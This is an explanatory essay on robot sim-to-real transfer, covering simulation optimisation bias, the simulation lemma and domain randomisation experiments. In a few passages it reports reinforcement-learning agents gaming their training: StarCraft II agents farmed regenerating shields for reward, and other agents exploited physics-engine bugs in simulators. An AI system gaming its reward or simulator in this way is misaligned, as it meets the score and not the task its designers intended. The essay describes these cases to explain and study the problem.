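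Jakobi tested the method with a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the first corridor, a light shone from the left or the right. At the junction, the robot had to turn towards the side the light had come from, so the network needed a simple form of memory.

The simulator represented the T-maze by using a model of an endless straight corridor twice. After a set distance, the program lifted the robot out of the first corridor, turned it ninety degrees and put it down in the middle of a second one. The robot then had a wall in front of it and open space on both sides, as at a real junction, but it also had a solid wall behind it, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors facing it gave high readings in some trials and low or random ones in others, so a policy could score reliably only by ignoring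 those readings.

Other features changed from trial to trial, including the corridor's width and length, the starting angle, the sensors' response and a small error in the wheel speeds. The whole program had about 300 lines of code. Networks that reliably did the task evolved in about four hours, during which the simulated robot gained the equivalent of 17 months of experience.

Jakobi put one of these networks on a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in corridors of three widths. The robot succeeded in all 60, even though the narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide and the simulated ones had been at least 13 cm. Sixty successes suggest a failure rate below about 5% under these conditions. But Jakobi tested only one network and didn't compare it with networks evolved without the variation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success came from the method.

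A second experiment used a robot with a camera that had to steer towards a white triangle and not a white square. Researchers had previously evolved policies for this task on the real robot, which took about 36 hours. Those policies were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator assumed very little about the lighting. A camera pixel aimed at a wall could take any value from 0 to 13, a pixel aimed at either shape took 14 or 15, and a pixel aimed at the floor or ceiling could take any value. Policies evolved in this simulator performed the task robustly on the real robot under the flashing lamps.

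Both simulators were inaccurate, but their inaccurate parts varied between attempts. The method requires the designer to identify the implementation aspects, and Jakobi warns that some are hard to spot. With too much variation, evolution may find no reliable policy. Modern domain randomisation also changes the simulator between attempts.

### Why does the best-looking policy disappoint?

Exploitation can happen even when a simulator doesn't overestimate success on average. Suppose engineers have 100 policies that would each succeed in 50% of real attempts. The simulator's estimate of each policy's success rate is off by a random amount, and these errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The engineers choose the policy with the highest simulated score. The largest of 100 such errors will average about 2.5 standard deviations above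 zero, or 25 percentage points. The chosen policy will therefore score about 75% in simulation but succeed in 50% of real attempts.

A wider search makes this worse. The top score among 10 such policies would be about 65%, and among 10,000 it would be about 89%. If the top policy scored well because the simulator's friction was wrong, for example, testing it again in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the friction would still be wrong in its favour.

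Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score can still be useful when some policies really are better than others. Suppose the true success rates also vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chosen policy would then score about 85% in simulation and succeed about 68% of the time in reality, which is still well above average.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*. Let ξ stand for physical properties such as mass and friction, which vary according to some probability distribution. *J*<sub>ξ</sub>(π) is the expected return of policy π under those properties, and *J*(π) is its average over the whole distribution. Training can use only a sample of *n* simulated worlds, so it maximises an estimate:

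$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{\xi_i}(\pi)$$

For any policy chosen in advance, this estimate is right on average. But the highest estimate among all policies is at least as high as the estimate for any particular policy π, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi')\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\pi)\big] = J(\pi)$$

This is true of every policy, including the one that is really best. The bias *b* therefore can't be negative:

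$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi')\Big] - \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;\ge\; 0$$

In the example with 100 equally good policies, *b* is about 25 points. It is zero only if the truly best policy scores highest, or ties for highest, in every sample.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person who is about to be shot straight up by a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, and wants to fly as low as possible. The person can adjust only the spring. To use made-up numbers, suppose the two planets are equally likely, and the height in metres is the square of the difference between the chosen spring setting and the planet's ideal setting, which is 0 on Mars and 2 on Venus. Someone who has practised on only one planet will choose that planet's ideal setting and expect a height of zero, but will average 2 metres, because half of the flights will reach 4 metres. The best compromise is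 a setting of 1, which gives a height of 1 metre on either planet.

The bias here is 1 metre, the difference between the expected height and the best achievable average height. The disappointment is 2 metres, because the chosen setting is also worse than the best one.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected overestimate can't grow as training uses more simulated worlds, and usually it shrinks. Their training method estimates how far a policy falls short of the best one for a sample of worlds, and stops training when the shortfall is small enough. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing devices without further training. But the proof assumes the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every simulated floor has too much grip, training on more of them won't remove that error.

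The ranking of policies can also change on a real robot. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, trained 2,304 walking policies for a small four-legged robot without varying the simulator. They tested ten on the robot, with simulated speeds ranging from 23 cm per second, the fastest of all the policies, down to 13 cm per second. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth in reality. This is consistent with a selection effect, though each policy had only ten minutes on the robot. Some also got tangled in the robot's cables much more than others, so the simulator's errors may not explain the whole change in ranking.

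### Exploits in recent simulators

Some newer simulators are neural networks trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied one for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained new versions of it on a public recording of 10,000 steps, then trained walking policies inside them. Some of these policies almost never fell in the learned simulator but fell in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics simulation. None of the versions trained from scratch produced a policy that walked in the conventional simulation; the policies either fell or stood still.

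One possible reason is that the robot never falls in the recording, so the part of the learned simulator that decides when a robot has fallen had no examples of a fall. A policy could move in a way that would topple any physical robot and lose no reward for it. The tests did not use a real robot, so they show exploitation of the learned simulator only as judged by a physics simulation, which Singh built by hand and which has errors of its own.

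More accurate predictions did not reliably solve the problem. The original developers' released model produced walking policies. Singh trained 18 copies of it further on data from the physics simulation, and all 18 then predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed. Accuracy tests like these use recorded movements, while a policy in training tries movements that nobody recorded and keeps the ones that score well, including any that score well because of a prediction error.

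Simulators with hand-written physics have similar weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, collected from researchers. In one, agents playing hide-and-seek repeatedly exploited bugs in a physics engine. Simulated navigation agents have also learned to slide along walls in a way real robots could not.

Another of their cases shows the difference between exploiting a reward and exploiting a simulator. In a version of the video game StarCraft II, agents got a reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regrew. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, instead of destroying the units. The game was working as intended, but the reward was badly designed. After the researchers fixed it, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

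Simulator errors can also mislead engineers by making a successful policy appear to fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes robot tests in which the policy put an object in its container and the simulator then threw the object out. The physics engine had calculated an overlap of about 2 cm between the object and the container's wall, although the two were not touching. A policy trained on such a task might learn to avoid a correct way of placing the object.

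### Scoring policies on how well they transfer

If the highest simulated scores come partly from the simulator's errors, one remedy is to also select policies for how closely their real behaviour matches their simulated behaviour, as Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) proposed in *The Transferability Approach*. They argue that this objective often conflicts with the simulated score, because the policies that score highest in simulation tend to exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly.

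Testing every candidate policy on the real robot would remove the advantage of simulation, so the researchers test only a few and measure how much each one's real behaviour differs from its simulated behaviour. A statistical model uses these measurements to predict the difference for candidates that have never run on the robot. Evolution then looks for policies that balance a high score in simulation against a small predicted difference, where no other candidate does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A policy that scores slightly less in simulation can therefore survive if it is likely to behave the same way in reality.

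With about ten trials on the physical robot, the method found policies that performed and transferred well. The researchers tested it on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. Jakobi's method needs no real trials during training, but the designer must know where the simulator might be wrong. The transferability approach can find some of those places by experiment.

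The method does not correct the simulator, so it can succeed only if some policies that perform well in simulation also work on the real robot. Its predictions of the difference between simulation and reality are also imperfect, and a search that minimises the predicted difference may favour policies for which the prediction is too optimistic. A real trial would expose the error, but ten trials can check only a few of the candidates.

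A related method, used with the ANYmal D simulator, needs no new real trials. It compares five predictors and reduces the reward wherever they disagree, which keeps the policy away from movements that the model predicts less reliably. Singh found that the disagreement was good at ranking predictions by reliability but greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with about 68% in a well-calibrated system. The penalty can therefore be larger where predictions are less reliable and still be too small to outweigh what the policy gains from an error.

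## Where do simulation and reality differ, and how much can a small difference cost?

A simulator can be wrong in many separate ways, and most of them cost little. A sliding puck shows how one wrong number can still ruin a policy. Suppose a robot arm pushes a puck along a table and lets go, and friction brings the puck to rest. If the puck leaves the gripper at speed *v*, it slides a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

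where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The policy has to stop the puck on a mark 17 cm away. The simulated table has μ = 0.3, so the policy learns to let go at 1 m/s. On the real table μ is 0.4, and the same push sends the puck only 13 cm.

This error doesn't lower the policy's success rate if stopping within 5 cm of the mark counts as a success, but the policy fails every time if the limit is 3 cm. The error also grows with the square of the speed, so a puck released at 2 m/s would stop 17 cm short. The policy can't detect the higher friction from the camera image, because a table with more friction can look exactly the same. But if the gripper pushed the puck all the way to the mark, the policy could track the puck and stop pushing there, and the wrong friction value would hardly matter.

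### Errors in the physics

Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real friction varies with how fast the surfaces slide past each other, that materials deform under pressure, and that a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators use simpler rules to save computing time, for example by treating a contact as a single point or a small spring. They also replace detailed shapes with coarser ones when they check for collisions. If a policy learned how hard to squeeze from these simplified contacts, a real pan handle may twist out of the robot's fingers.

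Most simulators also treat the robot as perfectly rigid, although real arms bend and vibrate under load and their gears have some play. A policy calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles. If the weight of a pan tilts a metre-long arm by half a degree, the gripper ends up about 9 mm from the position calculated from those angles. Soft objects are harder still, because a policy that learned to grasp rigid boxes hasn't learned how to grasp a bag that changes shape as the fingers close.

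Even a simulator with the right physics makes errors, because it moves time forward in small steps. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the puck slides about half a centimetre too far if the program uses its speed at the start of each step, and stops about half a centimetre short if the program uses its speed at the end.

### Errors between the command and the movement

A simulated motor usually delivers exactly the requested turning force immediately. A real motor takes time to respond, and very small commands may not move its gears at all. The delay can make fast movements jerky or unstable, because each correction takes effect too late.

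The policy usually outputs a target position or speed, and a *low-level controller*, a fast program inside the robot, calculates the electric current for the motors. Manufacturers often keep this software closed, and it may smooth the policy's commands, cap them or limit how quickly they can change. A wrist flick that was quick in simulation may be slow on the robot unless engineers have corrected the simulator's motor model with measurements.

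Delay makes a policy act on outdated images. If the gripper moves at 1 m/s and the image is 50 milliseconds old, the gripper is 5 cm past where the image shows it. The policy may also correct the same error twice, because the next image can date from before the first correction took effect. When messages stop arriving for longer periods, many robots slow to a safe stop, a behavior that simulators almost never include.

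Simulators also often leave out the battery. The force a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with temperature and age. A policy may therefore command an acceleration that the real motor can't deliver. If the arm reaches only 0.9 m/s before it releases the puck, the puck slides 14 cm even if the real friction matches the simulation.

Different errors can produce the same observed result. A puck released at 0.87 m/s on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 stops in the same place as one released at 1 m/s on a table with a coefficient of 0.4. An engineer who measures only where the puck stops can't tell whether to correct the table or the motor.

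Safety systems can also make a real robot behave differently from its simulation. Many real robots have virtual walls, boundaries in software that the arm may not cross. Suppose the shortest path to the cupboard crosses one. If the simulation leaves out the wall, the simulated arm goes straight through, but the real arm stops with nothing touching it. Because this never happened in training, the policy may keep giving the same command.

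### Errors in what the sensors report

Simpler simulators render images as if through an ideal pinhole. They leave out lens flare, coloured fringes, and the way fast-moving objects appear slanted when a camera records an image row by row. A policy that learned to find a pan by its crisp edge may miss the pan in a real image. Simulated depth readings also tend to be too clean. Real depth cameras lose readings beside the edges of objects and suffer interference from other light, and a policy can mistake the missing readings for free space, as with the shiny pan. Even so, Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images usually differ less between simulation and reality than colour images.

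Simulators often add random errors to sensor readings but make each error independent of the last. Real errors tend to persist, for instance when a patch of sunlight shifts every distance reading in the same direction. This matters for any policy that combines readings over time. If each of *n* readings has a typical error σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their average is

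$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The average of 25 readings with errors of 1 cm is accurate to 2 mm if the errors are independent, but only to about 7 mm if their correlation is 0.5. A policy trained with independent errors will rely too heavily on its average, and may close the gripper before it has located the handle accurately enough.

### Why does walking transfer better than hammering?

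The same errors do more damage in some tasks than in others. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares walking with hammering a nail. The walking policy that Figure trained in simulation worked on its real humanoid without changes. To explain why, Lee quotes Brian Machado, head of Bracket Bot, who said that "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor stays where it is whatever the robot does, so it is easy to simulate. A hammer moves in the hand, so the simulator has to reproduce the forces and friction between them accurately. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in simulation.

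To illustrate the problem, Lee uses a 2017 clip in which a policy trained by trial and error makes a simulated hand grip a simulated hammer awkwardly. The clip therefore shows an odd technique, not a failure on a real robot.

Recent results fit the comparison, though they don't test it directly. Kai Williams reports in Understanding AI (2026) that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than any human. The best time at the same competition a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Handling objects has improved more slowly. Physical Intelligence got a robot to do 10 tasks from a list of 15 that included peeling an orange. The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. But it had learned from people steering it by remote control, with about eight hours of examples for turning a sock inside out. Its failures therefore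 show that handling objects is hard even without a simulator, but not how much harder a simulator's errors would make it.

Some handling skills do transfer, as the cabinet-opening and cube-pushing policies showed. A hinge lets a door move in only one way. A robot that pushes a cube badly can usually push it again, but one that bends a nail has less chance to recover.

Some kinds of walking are also hard. Deepak Pathak, head of the company Skild AI, told Fortune (2025) that a robot skipping down a pavement interacts with nothing except the ground, whereas climbing stairs, like picking up a bottle, takes constant visual correction. Wear can also make a robot fall even when its walking policy is good. According to Williams, some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected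 a cable. Whether a task uses legs or hands is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is. It probably matters more whether the task depends on contacts that the simulator gets wrong, and whether the robot gets another try.

A stiff robot arm can make contact errors worse. Suppose an arm has to draw on a whiteboard that is 2 mm closer than in the simulator. An arm that holds its position with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre will press 10 newtons too hard, roughly the weight of a litre of water. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the excess is only 0.4 newtons. Quanta Magazine (2026) explains that roboticists get this effect by programming the arm to behave as if it had a spring attached, soft in the direction of the board and stiffer along its surface. The technique is over 40 years old, but it is not yet widespread in robots that learn.

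### How large can the loss be in theory?

A 1% error in a simulator can halve a policy's return, as it did in the two-state world where the policy could enter a state without rewards. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's return in simulation and in reality for any simulator with a known maximum error.

For a fixed policy, let *V*(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* in reality, and V̂(*s*) the expected return in the simulator. The rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and *R*. Let *P*(*s′* | *s*) be the real probability that the next state is *s′*, and P̂(*s′* | *s*) the simulator's probability. Let ε be the largest *total variation distance* between these two distributions in any state, meaning the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states.

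Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. The rewards cancel when one value is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\hat V(s)-V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s)-P(s'\mid s)\big)\hat V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\big(\hat V(s')-V(s')\big)$$

The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. No state is worth more than *R*/(1 − γ), the return from earning *R* forever, so the first sum is at most ε*R*/(1 − γ). The second sum carries forward the error in the value of the next state. If Δ is the largest error in any state, then

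$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With *R* = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the limit guarantees only that a policy with a perfect score in simulation will get a return of at least 1 in reality.

Part of the trouble is the proof. It lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which adds up to 200% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two worlds still share, which is at least 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%, after 200 steps. This gives the limit described earlier, which is lower but still large:

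| Largest error per step, ε | Simulation lemma's limit on the loss | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

Both limits compare how the same policy performs in the simulator and in reality. Training in the simulator can also produce the wrong policy, because that policy may score higher there than in reality, while the best policy may score lower. Lobel and Parr show that the trained policy's real return may therefore fall short of the best possible by up to twice the limit. For an error of 1%, the shortfall could be as large as 99.5 points out of 100.

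Errors in the rewards do much less harm than errors in the dynamics, because reward errors don't change where the robot goes next. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), a reward error of up to 0.01 per step adds at most 1 point to the limit.

### Why are real losses often much smaller?

The worst case occurs only if the robot makes a mistake it can never undo. Suppose the policy in the two-state world still has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into the state without rewards, but then has a 50% chance at each step of getting back. Its real return is about 98 instead of 50, although the simulator's largest error is still 1%. The cube-pushing policy also benefited from being able to recover from mistakes.

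The lemma also counts errors in states the policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability on one step in a hundred and is right on the rest, the limit falls to about 2 points.

But that average error can change as the policy learns. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a policy can learn to visit one wrongly modelled transition again and again. A low average error under an earlier policy therefore doesn't guarantee a low error under a later one.

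Total variation distance is also a poor measure of how much an error matters. If the simulated friction is 0.300 and the real friction is 0.301, the puck stops about half a millimetre early. The two stopping points are different states, so the simulator has put all its probability on the wrong one and ε is 1, as it would be if the puck had flown off the table. Some differences don't matter at all. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but every policy's return stays the same.

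### A limit for perception

The simulation lemma deals with dynamics. For perception, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave a comparable limit in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It applies to a model *h* that sorts images into two classes, such as "pan" and "not a pan". In a slightly simplified notation, its error rate in reality satisfies

$$e_{\text{real}}(h)\;\le\; e_{\text{sim}}(h)+D+\lambda$$

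Here *e*<sub>sim</sub>(*h*) is the model's error rate on simulated images. *D* measures how much real images differ from simulated ones, judged by the rules the model could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate on simulated images and at some rate on real ones, and *D* is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of simulated and real error rates that any single rule could achieve.

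The proof compares *h* with the rule *h*\* that achieves λ. On real images, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher on real images than on simulated ones, and on simulated images they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. The limit is therefore the sum of *h*'s error rate in simulation, *D* and λ. For example, if a model is wrong on 2% of simulated images, *D* is 20% and λ is 3%, then it is wrong on at most 25% of real images.

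Engineers can estimate *D* from unlabelled images, but λ depends on the right answers for real images, which they often lack. For example, the camera that swaps left and right reports "left" equally often before and after the swap, so *D* is zero, yet a model that was always right before the swap is always wrong afterwards. The limit still holds, but only because λ is 1, which nobody could learn from the images alone.

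The limit has other gaps when the model is part of a robot. It weights all mistakes equally, so overlooking a pan lid counts the same as overlooking somebody's hand. It also depends on the images coming from a fixed source, but a robot that misreads one image may move somewhere new and get a different kind of image next.

### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

Engineers usually can't know in advance where a simulation must match reality or how much a small difference will matter, according to Ben Recht, a computer scientist who works on control and learning. He writes in argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a set of notes for a 2026 graduate course, that the model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places". A crude model should be good enough if the robot can react quickly and strongly enough, but Recht argues that no one can say how quickly or strongly it must react without trying.

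Feedback is one reason it is hard to know. In another lecture from the course, which appears as Theory of Computing Report's *Small World Models* (2026), Recht explains that two systems can behave very differently on their own and identically under feedback. To take made-up numbers, let *x* be a joint's distance from its target and *u* the correction that a controller applies. The real joint and the simulated one follow different rules:

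$$\text{real: } x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t \qquad\qquad \text{simulated: } x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+0.4\,u_t$$

Without any correction, the real joint drifts away from its target, while the simulated one settles on it. With the controller *u* = −*x*, each joint's distance from the target shrinks to a tenth of its previous value at every step, so engineers who recorded the robot only while this controller was running could not tell the two rules apart. If a policy trained in the simulator then learns the stronger correction *u* = −2.2*x*, the simulated joint still settles, but the real one overshoots by more each time. This case is plausible because many robots always run with their low-level controllers on for safety.

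Every robotics student Recht has spoken to found that measuring the robot carefully made it work far better, and Recht advises including in the model any delay and noise between a command and the movement. But *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (Tu, Boczar and colleagues, 2017), which Recht co-wrote, found that simple models fitted to recordings are sufficient for various control tasks. Recht's lecture notes also mention a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car did as well as a more accurate one.

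*Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, by Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, compares two models' forecasts of a car's position as it was driven around a winding track. The simple model used only the car's geometry, and the other included the forces on the tyres. When both models worked in time steps of 0.2 seconds, the simple model's forecasts for 0.8 seconds ahead were off by 33 cm on average, and the tyre model's by 31 cm. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the simple model's error rose to 40 cm and the tyre model's fell to 27 cm.

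The simple model did better with the longer steps because two of its errors partly cancelled. It ignores the tyres' sideways slip, so it predicts turns that are too tight, while longer steps make the predicted turns wider. Accuracy that depends on errors cancelling is fragile. When the researchers used the simple model to steer the car along a wavy path, the car strayed by an average of 41 cm at 10 m/s and 108 cm at 15 m/s.

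Other work on cars suggests when the simple model stops being accurate enough. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) cites a finding that the simple model's error becomes very large once the sideways acceleration exceeds half of μ*g*, which is about 3.9 m/s² on a road with μ = 0.8. The wavy path required up to 1.6 m/s² at the lower speed and 3.6 m/s² at the higher one, so the faster run came close to that limit. *BayesRace* (2020) notes that engineers consider the simple model unsuitable for racing.

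A less accurate simulator can be better for training a robot to find its way around a building. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide Spot, a four-legged robot, to a given point. In the detailed version of the training, the simulator calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. In the simple version, it skipped this physics and just moved the robot to wherever the policy's command would take it. They then tested the policies on a real Spot, 15 times for each kind of training.

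| Simulator used for training | Physics of the legs | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Yes | 40% |
| iGibson | Yes | About 67% |
| Habitat | No | 100% |

The researchers give two explanations. The simple simulation ran much faster, so policies trained in it got about ten times as much experience in less than half the time. The policies trained in the detailed simulation also seem to have learned quirks of the simulated legs. Policies for a smaller robot succeeded in 49.8% of attempts in the detailed simulator they had trained in, but in only 22.3% in the other one, although both used the same physics engine. The real test covered only five routes in one lobby, and its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also depended on the manufacturer's controller, which already handled Spot's leg movements. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk,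 or to handle objects with fingers, still requires an accurate simulator.

Even for walking, an accurate simulator may be a bad place to start training. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) explain why for large humanoids in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. A policy begins by trying random joint positions, which make a small robot jitter, and the jitter soon turns into quick steps. A heavier robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up. If a robot is made *c* times larger in every direction, the stiffness it needs grows by a factor of *c*<sup>4</sup>, but the force of its motors grows only by about *c*<sup>3</sup>. A robot twice the size needs 16 times the stiffness but has only about 8 times the force, so random movements reach the motors' limits sooner and the policy learns less from them.

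The paper's method for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, uses two simulators. The first leaves out joint friction, delay and the motors' limits so that a policy can discover how to walk. A second policy then learns to copy the first one's movements in a simulator that engineers have checked carefully against the real robot. This second policy walked on Apollo without further training. The paper gives no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained only in the accurate simulator, so it shows that the method can work but not how much it helps. The result also only partly supports using an inaccurate simulator, because the policy that runs on the robot was trained in the accurate one.

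Accuracy may matter more when engineers use a simulator to compare finished policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found that changing the object in a simulated picking task changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking. It concludes that agreement with real tests depends mainly on the simulator's fidelity. A crude simulator that is good for learning to navigate could therefore be unreliable for choosing which policy to deploy.

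Dann and colleagues argue instead that a simulator should predict the return of every policy that engineers might want to use, even if it gets irrelevant details wrong. Matching only the best possible return would be too weak, since two worlds can offer the same best return for completely different actions. In their method, one program searches for the policy whose return the simulator gets most wrong, and another corrects the simulator there. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method gives engineers a way to look for Recht's "right places", but each correction needs data from the real system. On a physical robot, that means trying movements that the simulator may have got badly wrong.

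## Can a robot be trained to ignore what the simulator gets wrong?

Engineers often don't know which of a simulator's errors will matter, so they may try to train a policy that works in spite of them. A popular method is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy can't rely on any one version. It has four steps:

1. The engineers list the properties that the simulator might get wrong, such as friction, delay or the colour of the table, and choose a range for each.
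2. At the start of each attempt, a program draws a value for every property from its range.
3. The policy attempts the task in the resulting simulated world.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over many such worlds, and the program goes back to step 2.

In symbols, training looks for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

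where ρ is the distribution that the program draws the values ξ from, and *J*<sub>ξ</sub>(π) is again the expected return in a world with those values. Jakobi had evolved small networks in a similar way in the 1990s. The experiments that established the method for large neural networks date from 2017 to 2019.

How well this training works depends on which property the simulator gets wrong. A policy for pushing a puck can safely ignore the table's colour, which doesn't affect how the robot should push. Friction does affect it, so the policy needs either a way of pushing that works on every table or a way to estimate the table's friction.

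### Learning from unrealistic images

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the easier case with a formula. An image *o*(*x*, *e*) depends on relevant properties *x*, such as the position of a pan, and on irrelevant ones *e*, such as the colour of the table. The program draws *x* and *e* independently, and training minimises the average penalty

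$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\big[\ell(o(x,e),\,y)\big]$$

where *y* is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the network's answer. If the pan's position doesn't depend on the table's colour, a network that uses the colour gains nothing. The cookware robot learned its shortcut because its training images lacked this independence: pans usually appeared in kitchens.

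Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on networks that locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They did not try to make the simulated images realistic. Every surface had a random plain colour, gradient or chequered pattern. They also varied the lights, the camera's position and the number of other objects on the table, from none to ten. Because the colours were random, the networks had to recognise objects by size and shape.

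The networks located objects in 480 real images with an average error of about 1.5 cm. Their error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a gap remained, but they were accurate enough on real images to guide a gripper. A robot arm using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter.

The researchers also removed parts of the variation from the training images to see which mattered. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of surface patterns. When the training images never contained other objects, the average error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. The networks learned to ignore clutter only when they had trained with it, so engineers still have to work out which things to vary.

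### What does a wide range of friction cost?

The sliding puck shows why friction is harder. Suppose the engineers don't know the real table's friction and let the coefficient μ vary evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. A puck released at 1 m/s then stops between 8 and 25 cm away, so no single push can stop the puck at the 17 cm mark on every table.

If stopping within 3 cm of the mark counts as a success, the best single release speed is about 1.28 m/s. It succeeds on the 45% of simulated tables where μ is between about 0.42 and 0.6. On the real table, where μ is 0.4, the puck slides 21 cm and misses, so a policy can have the highest possible average return in simulation and still fail in reality.

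An alternative is to choose the policy that does best in its worst world:

$$\pi_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi}\; J_{\xi}(\pi)$$

If the return falls steadily with the distance from the mark, this rule selects a speed of 1 m/s. The puck then misses by at most 8.5 cm, overshooting the mark on the most slippery table and stopping short of it on the roughest. On the real table it stops 4 cm short, so this push fails too.

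The worst-case rule can also make a policy too cautious, because one extreme world can determine what it does everywhere. If the engineers added icy tables with μ as low as 0.05, the chosen speed would drop to about 0.55 m/s, and the puck would move only 4 cm on the real table.

A narrower range would solve the problem if it included the real table's μ. For example, a release speed of 1.15 m/s succeeds on every table with μ between 0.35 and 0.45. But to choose that range, the engineers would already need to know something about the real table.

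### Experiments with real objects

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. The arm could correct a bad push. They varied 95 properties of the simulation, including the mass of each part of the arm, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. The puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

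| Training | Success in varied simulations (100 trials) | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Randomisation, with the last eight observations and actions as extra input | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Randomisation, with a learned memory | 91% | 25 of 28 |

The first two rows show the effect of randomisation alone, and the difference between them is very unlikely to be luck, even with so few trials. The benefit of memory on the real arm is less certain, since the difference between 25 of 28 and 8 of 12 could plausibly be due to chance.

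Properties other than friction also mattered. The policy with a learned memory succeeded in 89% of real trials when everything varied in training. Its success rate fell to 48% when training kept the puck's friction fixed, to 29% when it kept the delay fixed, and to 25% when it left out sensor noise. The policy trained with full variation still succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of crisps attached to the bottom of the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

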